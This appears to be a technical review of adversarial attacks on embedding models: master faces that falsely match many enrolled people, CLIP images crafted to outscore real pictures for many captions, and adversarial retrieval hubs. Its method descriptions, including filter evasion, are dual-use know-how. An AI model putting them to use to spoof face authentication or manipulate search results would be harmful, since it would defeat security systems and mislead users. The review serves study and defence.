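A simple control would separate the two by running the same search on N orthogonal vectors and then on N random ones, using each model's own threshold and number of dimensions. If the curve for real faces matched the random one, the test would give no evidence of dense regions. If it were higher, repeating the search on random vectors with the same average and the same spread in each direction as the real embeddings would help show whether the excess comes from the overall shape of the data or from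 local clusters of similar people.

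## Does a face that matches many strangers show that identities are crowded together?

A face that matches hundreds of strangers shows that their embeddings are unevenly spread. The system may still tell those people apart, because one face can match every member of a group in which no two members match each other. Researchers have disagreed about such faces since 2021, partly because they used very different thresholds for a match.

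### From wolf samples to master faces

In biometrics, a wolf sample is an input that a system wrongly accepts as many different users. The name comes from a scheme that labels users as animals: sheep are easy to recognise, goats are hard to recognise, lambs are easy to impersonate, and wolves are good at impersonating lambs. Wolf samples that look like fingerprints or faces are called master fingerprints and master faces, but a wolf sample doesn't have to look like either. Master fingerprints came first, and they target small sensors, such as those in phones, which compare only part of a print and so have less detail to tell people apart.

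In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues searched computer-generated portraits for the ones most similar, on average, to everyone in a photo collection. Such a portrait, called a master face, typically matched 10 to 50 people. On one system, a master face had a false match rate of 35% on a separate evaluation set, compared with about 3% for ordinary faces. The team's explanation is that face recognition networks spread people unevenly in the embedding space, and the search finds a dense area.

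Part of the evidence for crowding is a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, in which the master face is surrounded by the people it matches. This evidence is weak because UMAP, the mapping method, rescales distances differently in different parts of the data, so a patch that looks dense on the map may not be dense in the original space.

The ages of the master faces are more informative. The master faces were elderly men for a system trained on CASIA-WebFace and boys for one trained on MS-Celeb. Both collections consist mainly of people aged 21 to 40, and a network trained on few photographs of children or old people probably separates their faces poorly. When the search used only photographs of women, the master faces were women too.

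Shmelkin and colleagues generated nine faces for each of three systems, choosing each new face to match people the previous ones had missed. Together, the nine matched 44% of the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) on FaceNet, 44% on SphereFace and 64% on Dlib. Many of the faces were of older people. The team suggests that white men over 60, a common group in LFW, vary less than younger men, so one face can match more of them.

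### What an even spread would predict

If people's embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere, every acceptance region of the same size would contain the same share of the population, and that share would be the false match rate. So no face, however carefully chosen, could match more strangers than any other.

This gives a simple test, as long as the strangers are not the people used in the search, because a search can always find a point that happens to suit a fixed list of people. Shmelkin and colleagues' nine-face results don't meet this condition, since they searched and scored on the same people. But they also searched for single faces using 4,038 people and tested them on the other 1,711. The best faces from their own search method matched 17% of the new people on FaceNet, 18% on SphereFace and 22% on Dlib. The FaceNet and SphereFace thresholds were set for a false match rate of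 about 0.1%, so on those two systems the best faces matched roughly 170 times as many strangers as an even spread of identities would allow.

Even a random search through generated portraits found one that matched 10% of the new people on FaceNet, so the search method matters less than one might expect. Some ordinary-looking faces are in a much more crowded part of the embedding space than others.

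Terhörst and colleagues object to the density explanation on the grounds that if many people clustered at one point, they would already be similar and might match each other. The false match rate limits how many of them can. If a face matches 17% of people, then about 2.9% of all pairs consist of two people it matches. At a false match rate of 0.1%, even if every pair that falsely matched were in this group, at least 96% of the group's pairs would not match. At a rate of 0.3%, the figure would be about 90%. The people are close enough together to share a master face, but the system can still tell nearly all pairs of them apart.

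### How much a loose threshold adds

Amada and colleagues created universal spoofing examples, which are photographs altered to lower their average distance to a large population. They tested the photographs on people not included in the optimisation. The photographs matched 99% of the test images on a network called VGG2 and 23–25% on InsightFace, a version of ArcFace. The researchers infer that the embeddings of different people are more "concentrated" than expected.

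Amada and colleagues set each threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common. These thresholds are very loose, and unaltered photographs already matched 6–11% of strangers. A rough calculation gives the match rate at a more normal threshold of 1 false match in 1,000. It assumes that similarity scores follow a bell curve, and that altering the photograph shifts the curve without changing its width. The match rates before and after alteration then determine the size of the shift, which gives the match rate at the stricter threshold. The first two columns of figures below are Amada and colleagues' results on LFW, and the other two come from this calculation.

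| Model | Unaltered photographs | Altered photographs | Shift, in standard deviations | Estimated match rate at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG2 | 7% | 99% | 3.8 | 77% |
| SphereFace | 7% | 58% | 1.7 | 8% |
| VGG | 6% | 34% | 1.1 | 2% |
| InsightFace | 6% | 25% | 0.9 | 1% |

The InsightFace result is therefore large mostly because of the threshold. A rate of 1% is still about ten times the ordinary rate, which an even spread would not predict, but it is far less alarming than 25%.

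VGG2 is different because the estimate stays high even at a normal threshold. A likely reason is that its embeddings share a strong common direction, which can let one point match nearly everyone without any local cluster of similar people. VGG2's network is a ResNet-50, and the standard ResNet-50 ends by setting negative values to zero and then averaging. Embeddings produced this way have no negative coordinates, so no two can be more than 90 degrees apart.

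The thresholds in Nguyen and colleagues' study also vary in strictness. For ArcFace, ordinary faces had a false match rate of 12–14%, and the best master face reached 26%. That increase is much weaker evidence about density than the jump from 3% to 35% on the other system.

### Do master faces work on other systems?

The early master faces rarely worked on systems other than the ones used to make them. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the network design, its training data and the photo collection at once, a master face beat the ordinary false match rate in only 1 of 48 tests. Amada and colleagues' best transfer, from InsightFace to SphereFace, reached about 10%, which is within the 7–11% range that unaltered photographs reached on SphereFace.

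Terhörst and colleagues tested this more widely. They ran the master faces published by Shmelkin's and Nguyen's teams against six newer models and three photo collections. At a threshold of 1 false match in 1,000, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, about as many as ordinary faces would. This held even on LFW, which both teams had used in their searches.

This is good evidence that an old master face is little threat to a new system. It is weaker evidence about whether the new systems have dense regions of their own, because nobody had searched for them. A face in a dense region of FaceNet's space may fall in a sparse region of ArcFace's.

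### How many separated people can one face match?

Terhörst and colleagues also asked how many people a master face could match if the system separated everyone perfectly. They defined the capacity of the space as the largest number of people who can all be farther than the threshold distance from one another. The maximum coverage is the largest number of these people whom one face can match. They computed both for 3 to 10 dimensions and used fitted curves to extrapolate to higher dimensions.

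For 512 dimensions and a threshold distance of 1.18 (about 1 false match in 1,000), the fitted formulas give a capacity of about 10¹⁰⁶ and a maximum coverage of about 4.5 million. The team concludes that even an ideal master face could match only a negligible share of the people the space can hold.

They warn that the extrapolated numbers indicate only rough magnitudes, and the capacity is too high even for that. A general bound by Rankin limits it to roughly 10⁴⁴. The coverage figure is somewhat too low. Suppose that every matched person has a cosine of exactly τ with the master face. Two of them fail to match each other if the parts of their embeddings at right angles to the master face have a cosine below

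τ / (1 + τ)

With τ at 0.304, this is 0.233, and at least 20 million directions can be that far apart in the remaining 511 dimensions. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension, while the fitted curve grows only as the cube of the dimension.

The conclusion about shares probably survives these corrections, but it compares the master face with a space filled to capacity, and real databases are far emptier. All 5,749 people in LFW could fit inside one face's acceptance region many times over without any two of them matching. Separating every pair of people therefore doesn't protect against a master face. Spreading people evenly through the space would, but pairwise separation doesn't guarantee an even spread.

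### The same model at 47% and at 0.23%

Nazari ran his search for nine high-coverage points on six models, most of them newer. The results depend heavily on which face detector crops the picture (MTCNN or RetinaFace) and on whether the threshold is strict or loose.

| Model | MTCNN crop, strict | RetinaFace crop, loose | RetinaFace crop, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 45.7% | 21.4% | 0.45% |
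| CosFace | 47.2% | 24.6% | 0.23% |
| AdaFace-IR101 | 32.3% | 22.5% | 0.37% |
| AdaFace-ViT | 6.6% | 28.8% | 2.4% |
| FaceNet (CASIA) | 37.3% | 58.1% | 41.4% |
| FaceNet (VGG2) | 24.2% | 34.8% | 25.6% |
| Nine ordinary faces | under 0.9% | about 3% | under 0.9% |

The last row shows the chance level, calculated from the false match rates. At the loose threshold, about 0.33% of different-person pairs match, so nine ordinary faces would match about 3% of people. The strict threshold produced no false matches in 3,000 pairs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.1%.

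With the strict threshold, changing CosFace's crop from MTCNN to RetinaFace cuts coverage from 47.2% to 0.23%, but accuracy changes only from 99.65% to 99.58%, or about four of LFW's 6,000 test pairs. The accuracy test can easily miss the problem. Under the MTCNN crop, CosFace's best single point matched 9.3% of people, so both people in a random pair would belong to that group less than 1% of the time, and even then they might not match each other.

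The networks may be reacting to the crop itself, although Nazari's experiments don't establish what the crop changes in the embedding space. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, by Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), reports that image properties such as contrast influence where networks place faces in that space, even though the networks learn only from identity labels. An unfamiliar crop might similarly shift every embedding in the same direction. The FaceNet results fit this idea, since the FaceNet models' coverage hardly depends on the crop, and the MTCNN crop comes from the same developer as the models. But the threshold may also differ between the crops, because Nazari recalculates it for each one. Comparing the average cosine similarity between different people's embeddings under both crops would help separate the two effects.

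### A rate that the test cannot measure

Nazari describes the strict and loose thresholds as two ways of rounding to a false match rate of 0.1%. LFW is too small for that description to be accurate. Paik and colleagues report false match rates on LFW that change in steps of 0.033%, or one pair in 3,000. LFW divides its pairs into ten equal parts, called folds, each with 300 pairs of different people.

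One false match among the 300 pairs in a fold is a rate of 0.33%, so the strict threshold, set for a rate of 0.1%, has to reject all 300. The loose threshold accepts exactly one. Both thresholds depend on the few most similar pairs in each fold, so one pair of lookalikes can shift them noticeably.

In a larger test, which gives a better idea of how strict the thresholds are, Paik and colleagues measured them for four recent models on photographs of more than 90,000 people.

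| False match rate | Cosine thresholds of the four models |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.18–0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.23–0.29 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.29–0.34 |

Nazari's loose thresholds for ArcFace, CosFace and the two AdaFace models are cosines of 0.19 to 0.23, which correspond to an actual false match rate of about 1 in 1,000. The strict threshold for ArcFace and CosFace is 0.36, which corresponds to a rate below 1 in 100,000 for all four of Paik and colleagues' models. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of models are similar but not identical. The fall in CosFace's coverage from 24.6% to 0.23% seems to come more from making the system about a hundred times stricter than from rounding.

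On this test, the strict threshold raises the share of genuine pairs that CosFace rejects only slightly, from 0.80% to 0.83%, but it raises FaceNet's share from 6.5% to 12%.

The lowest coverage figures are also too low. For CosFace, 0.23% is only 13 people, fewer than two for each of the nine points. Yet in the Joint-Threshold test, under the same settings, Nazari nearly always found one point that matched four random people. Nine such points would match 36 people, or 0.6%, even with the people picked at random. The coverage search evidently missed better points, probably because its smoothing term steers it toward the middle of a large cluster instead of a spot that matches a few more people. ArcFace and AdaFace-IR101 also scored below 0.6%, so none of these figures measures how safe the strict setting is.

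The high figures are more reliable evidence, even though Nazari searched and scored on the same people. If 5,749 embeddings were scattered evenly over 512 dimensions, a counting argument shows that no point would probably match more than about 75 of them at ArcFace's loose threshold, so nine points could match at most 12%. Nazari's nine matched 21.4%.

### What survives in an actual image

The figures so far from Nazari's study are for points in the embedding space. Images made from those points lose little coverage under the MTCNN crop (CosFace's coverage falls from 47.2% to 45.7%) but much more under the RetinaFace crop.

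For AdaFace-IR101 with RetinaFace and the loose threshold, coverage drops from 22.5% for the points to 7.2% for the images. Nine ordinary faces would match about 3%, so the images still beat chance, but by a factor of about two and a half rather than seven.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether master faces still produce false matches when photographed. They printed two master faces on plain and photo paper, displayed them on a laptop screen, and photographed them with two cameras. In 19 of 24 combinations, the photographs still produced more false matches than ordinary faces.

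### People who share an attribute

If embeddings are unevenly spread, age, gender and race are obvious possible causes. Kim and colleagues expected people who share an attribute to occupy the same part of the sphere, which they call an attributed subsphere. They reasoned that training arranges faces by similarity, and faces that share an attribute are similar in at least that respect.

A subsphere is more like a slice through the whole sphere than a small patch on it, and it can have room for many people's embeddings at right angles to each other. But it has fewer dimensions, which makes chance resemblances more common. The probability that two random directions have a cosine above 0.36 is less than 1 in 10¹⁶ in 512 dimensions, but about 1 in 8,000 in 100 dimensions.

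The success of Kim and colleagues' attack on Amazon's face comparison service is not itself evidence of crowding. Their analysis shows that, for an arbitrary target, a subsphere with k of the space's d dimensions contains a point whose average cosine with the target is

√(k / d)

Kim and colleagues note that this doesn't depend on how the faces are distributed. A subsphere with 66 of 512 dimensions is enough to reach a cosine of 0.36. Faces generated from the subsphere show the attribute, which is better evidence for attribute structure.

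A master face's appearance doesn't reliably show whom it matches. Paik and colleagues' master faces look like white men but also match women and people of other races. The researchers attribute the faces' appearance to the method that turns points into pictures, which relies on web photographs in which white men are overrepresented. The elderly men and boys in the earlier studies may also be misleading, because their appearance depended partly on an image generator.

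### Newer systems, tested on new people

Paik and colleagues provide the cleanest test of density in recent models. Their maximum-coverage search needs only purchased similarity scores. They ran it on one collection, then counted matches in two others.

The next table gives the share of LFW photographs matched by at least one of ten master faces, at a threshold that allows 1 false match in 1,000. "Transferred" means the team made the master faces using a different model, and "tailored" means they used similarity scores from the target model.

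| Target | Ordinary faces | Transferred master faces | Tailored master faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 1.0% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| ArcFace | 1.0% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| AdaFace | 0.9% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| Amazon's service | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.2% |

With full access to a model, ten faces matched 5.1%. Recent models therefore have busier regions, and these regions also affect people who weren't in the search. But the advantage is about fivefold, much smaller than the 170-fold advantage on FaceNet.

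Terhörst and colleagues' result also needs qualifying, because master faces made on one recent model and tested on three others matched about three to four times as many people as ordinary faces did. The models' dense regions seem to overlap, perhaps because all the models learned from similar web photographs.

The study's headline figure is that master faces matched up to 9.5 times as many photographs as ordinary faces within 30 attempts. This figure comes from five attempts on ElasticFace at a threshold of 1 in 100,000, where master faces matched 0.076% of the photographs and ordinary faces matched 0.008%. These percentages represent only a few photographs, so the exact ratio is uncertain. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which produced more matches, the advantage on the same model was 5 to 8 times. Against Amazon's service, the advantage ranged from less than 2 times to 6.6 times across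 all settings.

A stricter threshold can raise the ratio while lowering the number of people matched. In the bell-curve model, a face whose scores are 0.9 standard deviations higher than usual matches 4 times as many strangers as an ordinary face when the false match rate is 6%, and about 14 times as many when it is 0.1%. So the ratio is a poor measure of density unless the threshold is fixed.

### How crowded the matched people have to be

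One point can match everyone in a large group only if the members' average cosine similarity to each other is at least about the square of the match threshold. Nazari's coverage figures therefore imply a minimum amount of crowding. If nine points together match 21.4% of 5,749 people, at least one point matches 137 or more of them.

| Model and setting (RetinaFace) | People matched by the best point | Lowest possible average cosine between them | As an angle | Angle needed for a match |
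|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, loose | at least 137 | 0.05 | 87° | 77° |
| FaceNet (CASIA), strict | at least 265 | 0.29 | 73° | 57° |

FaceNet's result requires identities to be substantially crowded together, and it persisted at every threshold in Nazari's tests. ArcFace's result requires embeddings to lean only slightly in a shared direction, and could come from loose groups of people with similar attributes.

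Shmelkin and colleagues' 17% on new people, Amada and colleagues' 99% on VGG2, and CosFace's 47.2% under the MTCNN crop are all far above any plausible chance level, so they also require uneven density. Paik and colleagues' results require some unevenness too, but much less. A loose threshold accounts for most of the 25% on InsightFace, and tightening the threshold accounts for most of CosFace's fall from 24.6% under the RetinaFace crop. Even in FaceNet, the people a master face matches can be far enough apart that the system rarely mistakes one for another.

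## Why can one image fit many captions better than the right pictures do?

CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and captions in one space, usually gives a photograph and an accurate caption a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. An image that reaches 0.35 with a hundred captions therefore scores higher than the typical correct picture for each one. This is possible because the captions' embeddings are similar enough for one point to be that close to all of them.

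### How CLIP places pictures and captions

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which produce vectors of the same length. Training takes a batch of matched pairs and compares every image in it with every caption. For image i, with embedding xᵢ, the cosines with the captions y₁, y₂ and so on become probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / T)

Training raises the probability of the right caption for each image, and of the right image for each caption. The temperature, T, is also learned during training, and Liang and colleagues report a final value of 1/100.

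Only the differences between cosines matter in this formula, since adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. At a temperature of 1/100, a caption with a cosine of 0.30 gets about 3 million times the weight of one with 0.15. With that lead, the right caption already has nearly all the probability, so training does little to raise its cosine further.

As a result, images and captions occupy separate parts of the space, a separation called the modality gap. Liang and colleagues first described it, and also found it in models of video, medical images and protein sequences. In CLIP, the centroids of the images and the captions were 0.82 apart. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) needed only two of the 512 coordinates to tell every image from every caption in MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

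The gap does little harm to ordinary classification. In *Diversity and Diffusion*, Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023) found that ImageNet photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 with a text prompt for their class and 0.84 with the centroid of the class's images. Yet choosing the nearest prompt gave the right class 70% of the time, compared with 75% for choosing the nearest image centroid.

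Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap, the separation between image and text embeddings. Liang and colleagues found that two networks with random weights already put their outputs in separate cones. When they removed the gap before training, it grew back to 0.75. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) prove, under some assumptions, that training first flattens the image and text embeddings along the line between the two groups. Attraction and repulsion then cancel along this line, so training doesn't close the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reviews other explanations, including mismatched training pairs and too little training.

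The gap between the image and caption centroids accounts for only about half of the squared distance between a picture and its caption. The average squared distance between matched embeddings is the squared distance between the centroids plus the variance of the individual differences. A cosine of 0.3 means a squared distance of 1.4, and the centroids contribute 0.82², or 0.67. The rest arises because a picture's position relative to the image centroid doesn't exactly match its caption's position relative to the caption centroid.

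### The CLIPMasterPrints experiments

Freiberger and colleagues made single images for two sets of text. One set was the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, such as the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*, and the other was the names of 25 random ImageNet classes. The paintings scored 0.27–0.33 with their own titles and at most 0.20 with the other titles.

For each set, the researchers tried unrestricted pixel changes, changes of at most 15 brightness levels to an existing picture, and latent search, all with the minimum-similarity objective. The last two columns show the share of real test images that scored lower with their own class name than the attack image did.

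| Method | Cosine with the ten titles | 25 targeted classes | 975 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free pixels | 0.54–0.55 | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| Limited changes to a picture | 0.45–0.49 | 99.76% | 88.6% |
| Latent search | 0.32–0.38 | 97.92% | 74.0% |

ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so 99.92% means only one of 1,250 real images scored higher than the attack image. With the titles, the image from the latent search had a much smaller lead. It and *Las Meninas* both scored 0.33 with that painting's title.

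The free-pixel image looks like noise. The altered picture is still recognisable but has visible artefacts. All three images are fragile. Blurring a 75-by-75-pixel patch almost anywhere lowered the score by 0.1 to 0.2, a larger drop than for real paintings, so cropping could spoil the attack.

The effect weakened only gradually as the list of targets grew. When Freiberger and colleagues targeted all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the image still scored at least as well as most real pictures. They also attacked other models, targeting 25 to 100 classes. On a version of CLIP with a ResNet image network, the attack images scored about as well as real pictures. On BLIP and SigLIP, two later models, they scored clearly higher than real pictures.

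### How similar the captions have to be

One point can reach a given cosine with all the captions only if the captions' average cosine with each other is high enough. The shared-point formula gives that minimum.

| Number of captions | Average cosine needed to reach 0.30 | Average cosine needed to reach 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 0 | 0.21 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

One point can match ten captions as well as the right pictures do even if the captions' embeddings don't resemble each other at all, because a single point can have a cosine of 0.32 with each of ten vectors at right angles. For 1,000 captions, the embeddings need to be only slightly similar, and those of real captions are easily similar enough. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.51 between captions, and *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* reports 0.3.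 These averages give the captions' centroid a cosine of 0.71 or 0.55, respectively, with a typical caption. Levi and Gilboa's measurements of how far the captions' mean lies from the origin support the higher figure.

Real pictures don't reach this point because their embeddings stay on the image side of the gap. *GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) measured where photographs fall along the line from the image centroid to the text centroid. Their positions had a standard deviation of only 5.3% of the distance between the centroids, so a photograph halfway across would be more than nine standard deviations from the average.

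An attacker only has to cross part of the gap between image and caption embeddings. Liang and colleagues' figures imply that a typical image has an average cosine of about 0.15 with unrelated captions. Turning its embedding about 12 degrees towards the captions' centroid would raise that average to 0.30, the usual score of a correct match. Matching every target caption, including the hardest, takes a larger turn.

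Freiberger and colleagues' images went much further. The altered picture's embedding had a cosine of 0.29 with the original's, an angle of 73 degrees, although the two pictures look alike. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.47 between unrelated photographs, on a smaller version of CLIP. The altered picture's embedding had evidently left the region of ordinary images. Perturbation budgets of 10 levels or less worked poorly, which also suggests that the attack needs to move the embedding a long way. However, the cosine of 0.29 comes from a single picture.

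### Why the effect spreads to other classes

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the success on the 975 untargeted classes to their similarity in meaning to the targeted ones. To test this, they listed kinds of dog, vegetable, motor vehicle and musical instrument, and made an image for each list that targeted half of its entries. Each image usually scored only slightly lower on the other half.

But the test doesn't show whether the image for dogs also scored well on vegetables. It might have, because any point near the captions' centroid is fairly close to all captions, whatever their meaning. The painting experiment hints at this. With the untargeted caption "Random noise image", the attack images scored 0.22–0.27, the paintings 0.12–0.18, and actual noise 0.28. Since 25 random classes have few closely related classes among the other 975, the common direction probably explains much of the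 spread, and shared meaning adds to it.

### Moving the two groups together

If the gap between image and caption embeddings makes the attack possible, narrowing it should improve the real images' scores relative to the attack images' scores. Freiberger and colleagues halved the gap by shifting every image embedding towards the captions by a quarter of the gap, and every caption embedding towards the images by the same amount. This largely preserves the model's accuracy. They then measured how many real images of the 25 classes still matched their captions less well than the old attack images did, and made new attack images against the shifted model.

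| Method | Old image, shifted model | Remade image, shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| Free pixels | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Limited changes to a picture | 1.9% | 44.6% |
| Latent search | 1.3% | 38.6% |

The old images' failure is weak evidence by itself, because attack images often fail when a model changes. Freiberger and colleagues saw the same pattern with a defence unrelated to the gap. After they retrained CLIP to match attack images to a special label, the old image stopped working, but a new one scored about as well as real pictures.

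Geometry does predict the collapse, though. With Liang and colleagues' figures, the shift raises a typical correct pair's score from 0.30 to about 0.49, because the picture and the caption move towards each other. An attack image that has already left the image region gains much less. For example, one that scores 0.35 with the captions and has an average cosine of 0.2 with real images would rise only to 0.37.

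The same figures may also explain why remade images still work. The next table gives a rough calculation that assumes correct pairs start at 0.30 and compares them with the best point an attacker could choose for many captions.

| Embeddings | Typical correct pair | Captions' centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Half the gap closed | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Whole gap closed | 0.56 | 0.63 |
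| Each group's own centroid subtracted | 0.29 | no common direction |

The modality gap lowers the scores of real pictures, which explains part of the attacker's possible lead. Halving the gap cuts that lead from 0.41 to 0.17. Closing it completely would leave a small lead, because the captions would still share a common direction (anisotropy), which lets one point score well with all of them.

Subtracting each group's centroid removes both. In *SpLiCE*, this brought the average cosines within and between the groups to zero. One point could then match only about 12 unrelated captions more closely than a typical correct pair matches, since 1/√12 is 0.29. Freiberger and colleagues didn't test this variant.

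Changing the gap between image and text embeddings can reduce accuracy, depending on how it is done. Liang and colleagues found that closing the gap raised CLIP's training loss, and that the gap that gave the best accuracy was larger than the original on some tasks and smaller on others. Levi and Gilboa argue that the gap is useful because it lets CLIP treat an image and its caption differently. CLIP puts common images and captions near the mean of their own group and unusual ones further out, and a common image can have an unusual caption.

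Chowers and colleagues avoid the loss of accuracy by shifting only in directions along which the embeddings being searched don't vary. After the shift, the models changed their answers less often when the team added random noise to the embeddings or rounded them coarsely, and they were more accurate on reworded text. These results independently support the idea that the gap makes CLIP fragile, but none of the disturbances were adversarial.

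### Aiming at captions nobody has written yet

An attacker usually can't know the exact words of a future query. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, give the example of a seller who wants a product to appear in any search for handbags. An image aimed only at the caption "A photo of an elephant" ranked first for that caption but far lower for "A walking elephant".

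The Proxy Targeted Attack uses sample captions that contain the right keywords, 50 in the retrieval tests, and raises the image's average cosine similarity with them, which is again the centroid objective. To avoid detection, the attack can also move the image's embedding towards those of real pictures of the same subject.

The table shows how often an attack image ranked first for an MS-COCO caption that the attacker hadn't seen. The last column shows the results after a filter removed images with unusual embeddings, and it counts removed images as failures. The perturbation budget was 8 levels out of 255.

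| Model | One target caption | Proxy attack | Proxy attack with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 20% | 71% | 50% |
| LanguageBind | 29% | 87% | 65% |
| One-PEACE | 10% | 31% | 28% |

One-PEACE has the most scattered embeddings of the three models. This fits the shared-point formula, because when captions are less similar to each other, their centroid is further from each of them.

The paper also derives how the gap limits a hidden attack. Suppose the attacker's embedding can stray at most a distance ρ from the centroid of real images, the centroids are D apart, and the captions have a variance of σ². The smallest possible average squared distance to the captions is then

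(max(D − ρ, 0))² + σ²

A wide gap between image and caption embeddings helps an attacker outscore real pictures, but it also makes the attack image easier to spot, because it is harder to approach the captions while staying among the images. Among 100 reference points, the images aimed at one caption were nearly always the most unusual. The proxy attack's retrieval images were less conspicuous but still ranked in the most unusual 3–9%.

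These results support the role of the captions' centroid. They also limit the claim that attack images must lie far from real ones, because at least half of the images on ImageBind and LanguageBind passed the filter and still ranked first. But captions about one subject are more alike than the names of 25 random classes, so this task was easier than Freiberger and colleagues' task.

### Position along the gap

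GapAttack separates how well an image matches its target caption from where its embedding lies between the image and text centroids, two properties that usually change together. Sawai and Zhou altered each photograph to match one caption, such as "A photo of a" followed by a random class name. They added a term that keeps the embedding on the image side while its cosine similarity with the caption rises. The resulting images test how much position matters, but they are not multi-class adversarial examples because each has only one target.

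The researchers passed the embeddings from a CLIP model to other programs. A classifier that picks the nearest prompt chose the target class every time, with or without the extra term. Programs that write captions from an image embedding were more sensitive to the embedding's position. For these programs, the attack counted as a success if the target class was among the ten of 1,000 prompts closest to the written caption.

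| Caption writer | Target match only | Held on the image side | Pushed to the text side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on MS-COCO images | 44.0% | 57.4% | 36.0% |
| Trained on web images | 55.7% | 64.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained on text embeddings | – | 72.0% | 57.4% |

Even the captioning model trained on text embeddings did better with image-side attacks, so familiarity with image embeddings can't be the whole reason these attacks work better. The benefit also depends on the task. On ImageBind, keeping the embedding on the image side improved captions and generated pictures, but in image search it helped at three levels of target match and hurt at five. The perturbation budget was large, at 32 levels out of 255.

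An attacked image could have a cosine of 0.5 with its caption while staying, on average, where ordinary photographs lie along the gap. Real pictures score about 0.3 from the same position, so the gap can't be the only thing lowering their scores. Rough figures for CLIP support this, since a picture at the usual position could reach about 0.66 with one caption if the two lined up perfectly.

An image that matches several unrelated captions has to divide that alignment among them. By the same calculation, it could match about 12 captions as well as the right pictures do while staying at the usual position. The ten painting titles are within that limit at a score of 0.3, but not at 0.54. To match hundreds of unrelated captions, the image has to move towards the direction they share.

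## How does one item become the top answer to thousands of queries?

Hubs are stored items that rank first for unusually many search queries. They occur even in data that nobody has tampered with, and researchers call the tendency of data to produce them hubness. An attacker can make a far stronger hub than any that occurs naturally.

### Popular neighbours

In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) measure hubness using each point's k-occurrence, the number of other points that have it among their k nearest neighbours. Every point has k nearest neighbours, so k-occurrences always average k, and hubness describes how unevenly they are spread across the points.

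Take five points in a plane, one in the centre and four around it at slightly different distances, and let k be 1.

| Point | Distance from the centre | Its nearest neighbour | Times it is the nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | – | North | 4 |
| North | 1.0 | Centre | 1 |
| East | 1.1 | Centre | 0 |
| South | 1.2 | Centre | 0 |
| West | 1.3 | Centre | 0 |

If four points surround a fifth and are closer to it than to one another, the central point is the nearest neighbour of all four, although the average across the five points is 1. In a plane, a point can be the single nearest neighbour of at most five others, because with six, at least one would be at least as close to another of the six as to the centre. The limit is higher in more dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a central point can be the nearest neighbour of 200 others, placed at equal distances from it in both directions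 along every axis, because they are at least 1.41 times as far from one another as from the centre.

Random data show the same trend. Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a normal distribution and computed the skewness of their k-occurrences, for k = 5. Skewness is zero when the counts lie symmetrically around their average, and large when a few points have very high counts. The skewness rose from 0.12 in 3 dimensions to 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. It also tended to rise with the number of dimensions across 50 real datasets (correlation 0.62).

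Points near the centre of the data become hubs because they are, on average, a little closer to the others. A point's average squared distance to all the others is its squared distance from the centre plus a constant. In 3 dimensions this hardly matters, because 10,000 points fill the space densely enough for each to have others right beside it. In 100 dimensions, almost every point is far from all the others and at nearly the same distance from each, so the small advantage of a central position often decides which is nearest.

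If the embeddings have length 1, an item's average cosine similarity with the queries depends only on how closely its direction matches that of their mean. When that mean is zero, no item has a higher average than any other. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports that scaling normally distributed points to length 1 cut their skewness from 11.6 to 0.4 in the highest dimension tested. Real embeddings usually share a direction (anisotropy), and *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) finds that hubs persist under cosine similarity in the text models it studies. Hubs are weaker when documents form separate topic clusters, since the centre of the whole collection may then lie outside every cluster.

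In search, an item's count is the number of queries that return it. *HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 queries on 100,000 web passages, with ten results per query. That gives 69,800 results, so at least 30% of the passages would go unused with any model. With one model, 97.45% never appeared, and the remaining 2,550 or so were returned for about 27 queries each on average.

### One photograph for 21,000 captions

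Zhang and colleagues made adversarial hubs by targeting the centroid of 100 queries. They tested the hubs on 5,000 photographs from MS-COCO with five captions each, using ImageBind, a model that embeds pictures, text and sound in one space. Each hub started as a random photograph from the collection, and the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels out of 255.

If every photograph ranked first only for its own captions, each would be the top result for 5 captions. The strongest natural hub ranked first for 102 of the 25,000 captions. The adversarial hub ranked first for 21,136, or 207 times as many, although the attack used only 0.4% of the captions to make it.

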